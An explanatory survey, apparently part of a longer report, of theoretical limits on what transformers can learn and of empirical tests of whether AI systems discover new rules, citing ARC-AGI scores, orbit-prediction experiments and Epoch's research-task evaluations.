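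Kim and Suzuki proved that a simplified one-layer transformer can learn the task in a single gradient update if it receives the correct results of earlier steps. If it has to use its own results instead, it needs more updates and a way to check those results, so that early mistakes do not distort what it learns about later steps.

An experiment by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues combined parity with perception. Each example was a set of small images, each showing one sloping line, and the network had to determine whether the number of upward slopes was odd or even. Training on the final answer alone became much slower as the number of images grew, until the network made no progress. Training that also used the correct slope for each image worked far better, even with an eighth as many steps. A network that can easily learn to recognize each line's slope may therefore still fail to learn a simple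 rule about several lines, which is a counterexample to the idea that whatever trains perception will also train reasoning.

The extra labels in these results come from someone who already knows the subset, and they reveal it piece by piece, so the results don't show that gradient descent can discover the intermediate steps. Wies and colleagues extended their proof to every function that a computer can calculate in polynomial time, meaning the number of operations grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. A network can learn any of these functions with enough intermediate labels, but under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method of any kind can learn some of them without such labels. That limit would apply to brains too, and animal trainers have long used a similar remedy called shaping, guiding an animal through intermediate tasks.

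An LLM gets many intermediate results from its training text, because textbooks and worked solutions show the steps. Even rare examples can be enough. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) describes transformers trained to compute the parity of 50 bits from a mixture of bare answers and a few step-by-step solutions. They could not solve new strings after next-token training alone, but they could after reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer. This is probably because the models occasionally wrote out the steps and were right more often when they did, so the reward reinforced writing them out.

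### Problems that need many steps in a row

Hidden parities are easy for a network to represent but hard for it to learn. Other tasks are hard to represent at all in a transformer that has to answer immediately. One example is working out the final order of five cups in a row after a list of moves, each of which rearranges all five. A person would apply the moves one at a time, so 1,000 moves would take 1,000 steps. A parallel computer could combine neighbouring moves in pairs, reducing 1,000 moves to 500, then 250, and so on, and finish in 10 rounds. A million moves would take 20 rounds.

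A transformer processes all its input positions at once, but it has a fixed number of layers. If each round of combining takes at least one layer, a long enough list will need more layers than the transformer has. Most computer scientists believe that no cleverer method can solve the problem in a fixed number of rounds, though nobody has proved it. They write this belief as TC⁰ ≠ NC¹. TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve using a reasonable number of components, and the cup problem is among the hardest in the larger class NC¹.

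*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) analyzes how much a transformer gains from writing intermediate steps. The table gives the results for an input of n tokens, with the approximate number of steps when n is 1,000.

| Steps written | For n = 1,000 | Problems a transformer can solve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only those in TC⁰ |
| About log n | 10 | At most slightly more |
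| About n | 1,000 | Also the cup problem and others that require tracking a fixed number of possible states |
| Up to any fixed power of n | 1,000,000 for n² | Exactly those solvable in polynomial time |

In the cups example, the model can write down the new order after each move and use it to work out the next one. This may help explain why a row of dots did not improve accuracy in Wei and colleagues' experiment, since the dots stored no intermediate results.

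The positive results assume an idealised form of attention and a slight change to the standard design. The negative result is more robust, and *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends it to transformers that calculate with far more precision than real ones. But it applies to perfect accuracy on inputs of unlimited length, so it doesn't rule out a network with enough layers for every list of moves it is actually given. All these results also concern what a transformer could do with some setting of its weights. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) calls relating them to the behaviour of trained models a central challenge.

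Merrill and Sabharwal attribute the limit to the lack of recurrent connections, which would feed a network's results back into it. The brain has many such connections, so it can keep working on a problem for as long as necessary. In a tenth of a second, however, it has time for only about 10 successive steps, so it would presumably fail on a long list of moves too. The limit therefore applies to a person's quick glance and a transformer's immediate answer, but not to slow thought in either.

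### Tasks with no local clues

Parity is an artificial puzzle. In *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024) studied whether more ordinary reasoning is also hard to learn, using chains of inference such as "a implies b, b implies c, so a implies c". Following such a chain amounts to finding a path between two points in a network. When the connections were random, a transformer soon reached more than 80% accuracy, but it seemed to rely on shortcuts, such as the fact that points with many connections are more likely to have a path between them.

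To remove the shortcuts, the researchers arranged the points in either one loop of 2n points or two separate loops of n points. The transformer received a list of the connections and had to determine whether two given points were in the same loop. If n is 7, any six connections look the same in both cases, because closing a loop of seven takes seven connections. The transformer therefore gets no information about the answer unless it combines at least seven connections.

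Abbe and colleagues define the globality degree as the smallest number of input tokens that must be considered together to get some usable information about the answer, beyond what the count of each token reveals. They conjecture that a transformer trained from random weights can efficiently learn to do better than chance only if this number stays constant as the input grows. In their experiments, a transformer with 10 million weights failed when n was 7 or more, even after 100,000 training steps with 512 new examples each. The amount of training that larger models needed also rose rapidly with n.

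The proof of this "globality barrier" covers only a variant of the loop task and relies on technical assumptions about training. In that variant, giving the transformer space to write did not help if nobody taught it what to write. Teaching it to list the points along the path helped, because finding each point depends on only a few tokens.

A transformer that had learned the steps could still fail on problems that needed more of them. One trained on paths of 6 connections failed on paths of 12. It succeeded when the researchers hid all but the latest step, so that it had to learn a rule for getting from one step to the next. With the same technique, transformers trained on parities of up to 30 bits could handle 50 to 55 bits, and those trained to add numbers of up to 10 digits could add 18-digit numbers.

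It is less clear whether the barrier applies to brains. The proof assumes random starting weights, but an adult brings prior learning to a new puzzle, as does a pretrained LLM. People would probably also have to trace a large tangle of loops with a finger rather than see the answer at a glance. But they can choose to do this without being taught about loops, so the important question is whether a network can find useful steps on its own.

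### What reinforcement learning can discover

*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander et al., 2026) studies this question with a similar task. The model receives the connections of two separate chains and a starting point, and must name the last point of the chain that contains the starting point. It can write any number of intermediate points. In training, it is given no example steps, only a reward of 1 if it reaches the correct end and 0 if it reaches the other.

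For a simplified one-layer transformer, they proved that this reward can teach the model to walk along the chain one point at a time. The outcome depends on the training problems:

- If enough of them start near the end of a chain, the model learns the method in polynomial time. It can then solve problems that start much further back than any it has practised.
- If almost all of them start far from the end, its behaviour barely changes even after an exponentially long time.

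The easy problems matter because they show which step earned the reward. When the starting point is next to the end, a correct first step earns the reward. But if the end is 50 steps away, an untrained model wanders between the chains and reaches either end about equally often, so the first step has almost no effect on the reward. The rule for the next step is the same everywhere on the chain, so a model that learns it from short problems also solves long ones.

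The reward did not depend on length, so a model that wandered back and forth along the correct chain could have earned almost the full reward. Training still led the model to take the direct route. Ran-Milo and colleagues report that experiments with Qwen language models on mathematical problems support the theory, though the proof covers only the simplified model.

This result can be reconciled with Abbe and colleagues' finding that space to write is useless without instruction, because their loop task had no easy versions to learn from, while the chain model started with a slight ability to take correct steps. Together, the results suggest that gradient descent can discover a method of reasoning when easy problems lead up to hard ones and the model already succeeds occasionally. Reasoning models meet both conditions in school mathematics. A research problem that requires a wholly new kind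 of step may have no easier versions to practise on. People also learn mathematics from easy problems first, so they may depend on the same conditions.

### A proof that human-like AI is intractable

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, make a far broader claim. They argue that no method, present or future, can learn human-like cognition from data in a realistic amount of time, and that any system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy".

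In one thought experiment, an engineer has perfect examples of how people behave in different situations and must find a program, within a length limit, that behaves like a human slightly more often than chance. If 4 of 1,000 possible responses would be human-like in each situation, guessing succeeds 0.4% of the time, and the program needs to do only a little better. The method for finding the program may also fail often, as long as it has a reasonable chance of success.

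The proof relies on an abstract problem about strings of bits, each with a label of 0 or 1. Either some short, efficient program predicts every label perfectly, or no program of that length does noticeably better than a coin toss. In 2022 Shuichi Hirahara proved that telling these two cases apart is intractable. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Suppose that a fast method could learn human-like behaviour from examples.
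2. Give it the labelled strings, treating each string as a situation and each label as a behaviour.
3. Run it many times and test the resulting programs on new strings.
4. If the best program clearly beats chance, a perfect program must exist. Otherwise, almost certainly, none does.
5. The method would therefore solve Hirahara's problem quickly, which is impossible, so there is no such method.

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*, Guerzhoy (2024) objects to the second step. A method for learning human behaviour has to work only on human behaviour, which is highly structured, whereas Hirahara's strings can follow any pattern. If the proof were valid, replacing "human behaviour" with "the labels of ImageNet photographs" would prove that image recognition is unlearnable too, although networks have already learned it.

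A possible defence of the proof is that people can carry out any algorithm with pen and paper, so human behaviour includes patterns as hard as Hirahara's. Guerzhoy answers that people may only use algorithms close to ones they already know. They also write down intermediate steps, and data that included those steps could be much easier to learn from, as the parity results show. Without those steps in the data, the task might become unreasonable, like predicting messages encrypted with a secret random key.

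Guerzhoy convincingly objects in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026) that the proof shows only that some functions are unlearnable, not that human-level language is one of them. Even a valid proof would apply only to imitating people, and a machine could reason well about mathematics without behaving like a person.

The theorem covers every learning method, so it would also imply that children cannot feasibly learn from the people around them. Children do learn this way, because their brains start with inductive biases that suit the human world, and the proof does not account for such biases. Guerzhoy adds that a physical process on Earth did produce human minds. If producing them were intractable, either hard problems have unexpectedly fast solutions or an exponentially unlikely event took place. This second argument is weaker, because evolution did not have to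 copy existing behaviour from examples.

### Whether the limits depend on the exponential time hypothesis

The refutation of the exponential time hypothesis does not affect the limits on learning described here, which rest on other assumptions or none.

| Result | Unproven assumption |
|---|---|
| The weak gradient for hidden parities | None |
| Wies and colleagues' functions that nobody can learn without intermediate labels | Cryptographic or similar assumptions |
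| Merrill and Sabharwal's limit on immediate answers | TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ |
| Abbe and colleagues' globality barrier | None for the proven case, but the general claim is a conjecture |
| Ran-Milo and colleagues' proof that the chain task needs written steps | TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ |
| van Rooij and colleagues' theorem | The hardest problems in the class NP have no fast randomised solution |

The assumption behind van Rooij and colleagues' theorem is the closest to the refuted hypothesis, because 3-SAT is one of the hardest problems in NP. But the hypothesis was a much stronger claim about how long 3-SAT takes. An algorithm that solved 3-SAT with n variables in 2 to the power √n steps would refute the hypothesis but still be impractically slow. With 10,000 variables, it would need about 10³⁰ steps, while an algorithm that took n³ steps would need 10¹². The new algorithms are even slower for large n.

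The refutation is still a reason to be less confident in the other assumptions, since researchers had relied on the hypothesis for years without a proof. If any of these assumptions were false, the result that depends on it would lose its support, and there would be one less reason to think the task is out of reach.

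## Tests of whether trained systems form new rules and concepts

Besides solving problems that others have posed, scientists have to find rules that nobody has taught them, invent concepts to express those rules, and judge which ideas are worth pursuing. The recent proofs and protein designs are weak evidence of these abilities, because people chose the problems. Several groups have tested the abilities more directly, using unfamiliar puzzles, simulated planets and real research tasks.

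### Intelligence as efficient learning

In 2019, Chollet defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, taking into account what a system already knew and how much experience it had. Suppose two programs reach the same standard at a new game, one after 10 rounds and the other after 10,000. The first learned more efficiently, unless its designers had built in the strategy or trained it on nearly identical games. The ARC puzzles are meant to allow a fair comparison by requiring only knowledge that almost everyone has, such as what an object is and how to count.

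The following one-row puzzle is a simple illustration in the same style. Each number stands for a colour, and 0 is an empty cell.

| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 2 0 0 0 0 5 | 2 2 2 5 5 5 |
| Example 2 | 7 0 0 4 | 7 7 4 4 |
| Test | 3 0 0 0 0 0 0 8 | ? |

A rule that fits both examples is that the colours spread inwards until they meet, which gives 3 3 3 3 8 8 8 8 for the test. The first example alone suggests that each colour spreads two cells, but in the second each spreads only one. Real ARC puzzles use two-dimensional grids and need a different rule each time, so memorising the rule of one puzzle helps little with the next.

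### Scores on three generations of ARC

ARC-AGI-1 and the harder ARC-AGI-2 consist of grid puzzles, while ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based games without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that players must explore to learn how a game works, infer its goal, and plan how to reach it. People can solve every game. According to R&D World, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score among leading models when the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, at 0.50%. The table shows some later results published by ARC Prize.

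| Model (2026) | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 (July) | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 (September) | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (September) | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.4% |
| Inkling 2 Small (November) | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 (November) | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

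OpenAI's score on the games rose from about 8% to nearly 100% in two months. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small scored about the same on the grid puzzles but 70 points apart on the games. Inferring a rule from prepared examples therefore seems to be a different skill from discovering one by experiment, though differences in how the models kept track of the games might explain part of the gap.

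To compare models with people, the foundation tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of actions among those who completed each level. GPT-6 Astra, the largest version of GPT-6, used fewer actions than the median on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had wrongly expected models to need many more actions than people even when they solved a game.

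Astra was much more expensive, however. Its best run cost $18,817. The foundation paid people $115 for a 90-minute session, in which they tried about nine games, plus $5 for each game they completed. Astra's run cost as much as about 160 sessions before bonuses.

### How much depends on memory during the game

The foundation tested Astra with two harnesses, the programs that connect a model to the game. The standard harness carried forward only the notes Astra selected. The other used OpenAI's tools, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condense long conversations.

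| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | OpenAI's tools |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The weights were the same in every run, so this comparison isolates the effect of deployment. A model that had seemed mediocre scored nearly perfectly when it had a better memory of the game. Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning turned off, when there should have been little hidden reasoning to preserve, so much of the improvement probably came from keeping a fuller record of the game.

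Astra's notes also show it forming rules. It invented a compact notation for each game, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for an ordered series of changes to coloured mechanisms. Nobody had told Astra what the mechanisms did.

The scores take into account a model's actions in the game but not its earlier practice, so they do not isolate the effect of training. Chollet's definition includes both. If developers had trained a model on thousands of similar games, it would need few actions to learn another. The sudden rise in scores might reflect such practice, a more general improvement, or both. ARC Prize does not regard the result as proof of general intelligence, because the games have fixed goals and rules that always work the same way. Research problems often have neither feature.

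### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Researchers can run a controlled test of discovery by training a network from scratch on data that obey a known law. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems. The transformer received the planets' positions at regular intervals and learned to predict the next ones. It was very accurate on solar systems it had not seen. A hundred steps ahead, its average squared error was about a thousandth that of a baseline that assumed the planet had not moved.

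The planets followed Newton's law of gravitation, under which the force between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. To test whether the transformer had learned anything like this law, the researchers trained it a little further to output forces instead of positions. If it already represented the masses and distances, it should have needed only a few examples to predict other forces correctly. They call this method an inductive bias probe, because how a network generalizes from a few examples shows which solutions it tends to learn.

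The researchers then used a program to search for a formula that fitted the transformer's predicted forces. Five random samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, all wrong. One formula, cos(cos(2.19 × *m*)), where *m* is a mass, did not include distance. When the researchers applied the same search to a simple comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, they recovered Newton's law all five times.

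An experiment with the board game Othello suggests how a network can predict well without learning the underlying structure. The researchers trained networks to predict moves, then trained them further to reproduce the board. The networks often got the board wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed the same next moves as the real one, so a network didn't need to tell them apart to predict a legal move. Learning to predict moves still helped with some new tasks. A transformer first trained to predict moves could judge which player had more pieces with 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for one without this training.

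The force test is harder than it looks because a planet's orbit depends very little on its mass. A light planet and a heavy one at the same distance from a star accelerate at almost the same rate. Vafa and colleagues partly dealt with this by supplying two correct forces from each solar system in the test, which is enough to work out how the masses contribute. They also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and the search again found a wrong law, in which force fell exponentially with distance. Under this law, doubling the distance from 1 unit to 2 would reduce the force to 37% instead of the correct 25%.

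Another objection is that the transformer had less evidence than Newton did. Newton could compare the Moon with falling objects on Earth, which gave him a reason to look for a law that covered both. The transformer was trained only on orbits, which Kepler's ellipses describe very well without any concept of force.

Vafa and colleagues also gave a smaller test to three reasoning models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). The models received a planet's positions and ten force values, without being told that the values were forces, and had to predict the remaining values. Most of their predictions were poor. The models' training text almost certainly included Newton's law, so the test showed a failure to recognise a known law in unfamiliar data, not a failure to discover a new one.

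### Changes that led to Kepler's and Newton's laws

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, argue that the original transformer failed partly because of how it received the coordinates. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and represented each bin by its own list of initially random numbers. Neighbouring bins therefore started out no more alike than distant ones, and the transformer had to learn from the data which bins were close together. It learned this only roughly, so it could not calculate distances precisely.

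Liu and colleagues gave their transformers exact coordinates instead of bins. They also added random noise to the past positions during training, so that the transformers learned to handle their own small errors. These transformers predicted orbits better than those using bins, but Newton's law did not appear clearly until the researchers also limited the transformer's input to the last two positions.

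Two positions are enough because they show how fast the planet is moving. Suppose a planet moves along a line from 10 to 12 in one time step. With no force, it would reach 14 next. If gravity slows it by 1 unit per step, it will reach 13. A network that is given only the last two positions must compute this correction from where the planet is. A network that is given 100 positions can instead fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve.

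To find out which method each transformer used, the researchers tried to calculate the ellipse's shape and the force as weighted sums of that transformer's internal activity. A score of 1 means a perfect match.

| Positions visible | Shape of the ellipse | Force |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | About 0.9 |
| 2 | About 0.9 | 0.999 |

Gradient descent trained both transformers, so the learning method can't explain the difference between them. A simple shortage of training doesn't seem to explain it either. In a related experiment with simple waves, adding data helped much less as the dataset grew, whereas using fewer bins helped a great deal. These results support Goyal and Bengio's view that gradient descent can find deeper structure if the network has suitable inductive biases.

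But Liu and colleagues chose two positions because they already knew the form of Newton's equations, and they knew to look for force in the transformer's activity. Scientists who study an unknown law have neither advantage. The researchers also did not test whether the transformer could use its representation of force on new tasks, as Vafa and colleagues' probe requires.

The transformer that saw more positions used Kepler's method and predicted orbits more accurately than the one that used Newton's, because fitting a whole ellipse is less sensitive to noise. Someone who compared only their predictions would therefore have chosen Kepler's method. Newton's law has the advantage of also applying to falling apples and tides, but a network trained only to predict orbits gets no reward for that.

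### Discoveries that a model has not read about

Researchers can't easily tell whether an LLM could have made a famous discovery, because its training data describes the discovery. A cleaner test would be to train a model only on text from before the discovery. For example, researchers could train a model on physics written before 1905, give it the evidence that puzzled physicists at the time, and see whether it arrived at special relativity.

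Success would be strong evidence that gradient training can produce new concepts, provided that the training data contained no later text and the prompt contained no hints. Failure would be harder to interpret, because much less text existed in 1905 than today and the model might fail from having too little training data. Researchers could partly control for this by training another model on the same amount of modern text and comparing how well the two reasoned about familiar physics.

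A similar test uses a discovery too recent for existing models to have read about. The research group Epoch AI built one, InnovationEval, around a technique for training language models in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. AI agents had to find a technique that improved performance as much. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, report that the agents' best efforts achieved only 15% of the original technique's improvement, despite experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing.

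This result is direct evidence that the agents are weak at open-ended research, but it concerns a single technique. The comparison is also demanding because Epoch chose a human idea that had already succeeded. Many human researchers trying to improve the same kind of training would also have failed to match it. The agents were complete systems that ran their own experiments, so it is unclear whether they fell short because of the limits of gradient training, a lack of relevant practice, or a poor experimental setup.

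### Research as an everyday job

Epoch has also tested models on its own work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that these tasks require models to gather context and use tools, and that Epoch holds the results to the same standards as its staff's work. In October the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% on the scoring criteria.

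*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that none of six models met the standard for employees on any task. The six included GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, which lead Epoch's index of benchmark results. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work.

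Poor judgement limits what a system can gain from making more attempts. If a model writes ten research plans and one is excellent, a good judge would choose that one, but a random pick would find it only a tenth of the time. No program can identify the best plan the way a proof checker identifies a correct proof. Judgement is also harder to train without such a program, since reinforcement learning needs a reliable reward.

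Epoch's test measures how useful deployed systems are, so it can't show which of these weaknesses come from gradient training. Telling a model to write and compare several drafts might make it rely less on its first attempt, without any change to its weights. A model also has to find out during the task about past projects and preferences that an organisation's employees already know. More context would help with that, but wouldn't necessarily make the model better at recognising an original idea.

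### Mistakes on questions that people find easy

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested models on 544 simple questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 groups of four, each with an original question and three close variants. The researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, and only groups in which at least three of four people had answered the original question correctly.

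The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. To measure consistency, the researchers calculated how often a model would answer all four questions in a group correctly four times in a row. The five models averaged 86% on this measure. The standard is strict, because a model with an independent 1% chance of error on each answer would get all 16 right only 85% of the time. People answered 91% of the original questions correctly, so the best models were at least as accurate as a typical person on a single try.

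Across all 18 models, errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers. The most common mistakes were misjudging a position, direction or path (31%) and miscounting objects (23%). Another AI model classified the mistakes, but a second one also classified them and produced almost the same figure for perception. About 58% of the questions included a picture, so pictures would have caused many of the mistakes even if they were no harder than text.

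The clearer evidence that models find pictures harder comes from comparing categories. People and models had trouble with different things:

- People were least accurate on mathematical and rule-following questions (76%) and most accurate on vision (84%), measured on a larger set that included questions later removed as too hard.
- Models were most accurate on mathematical and rule-following questions (98%) and least accurate on vision (83%).

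More reasoning did little to help with vision. When Kelly and colleagues lowered the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, its consistency score fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on vision. The model's weights stayed the same, so these drops came from the change in reasoning effort. The differences between models can't be traced to a single cause in this way, because the study did not control how much training each model had received or on what data.

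*HumanSightBench* (2026) provides similar evidence from a larger set of visual questions. It contains 2,876 questions that people can solve, but the best of eight models answered only 65.6% correctly within three tries.

In these tests, gradient-trained models could prove deep theorems but still miscounted objects in a picture, which undermines the assumption that perception is easier than reasoning. One possible reason is that models get more training on text and checkable mathematics than on examining pictures closely, but neither test checked this by varying the training.

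These tasks differ from the ones on which vision networks succeeded earlier, so the results do not overturn that success. People took a median of one minute to answer the visual questions in *Humanity's First Exam*, far longer than the tenth of a second in Sutskever's argument. Counting mugs without steam combines perception with a simple form of reasoning, because a person has to look at each mug in turn, apply a rule and keep a tally. The models also had no tools for enlarging part of an image, and might have avoided some of their mistakes with such tools.
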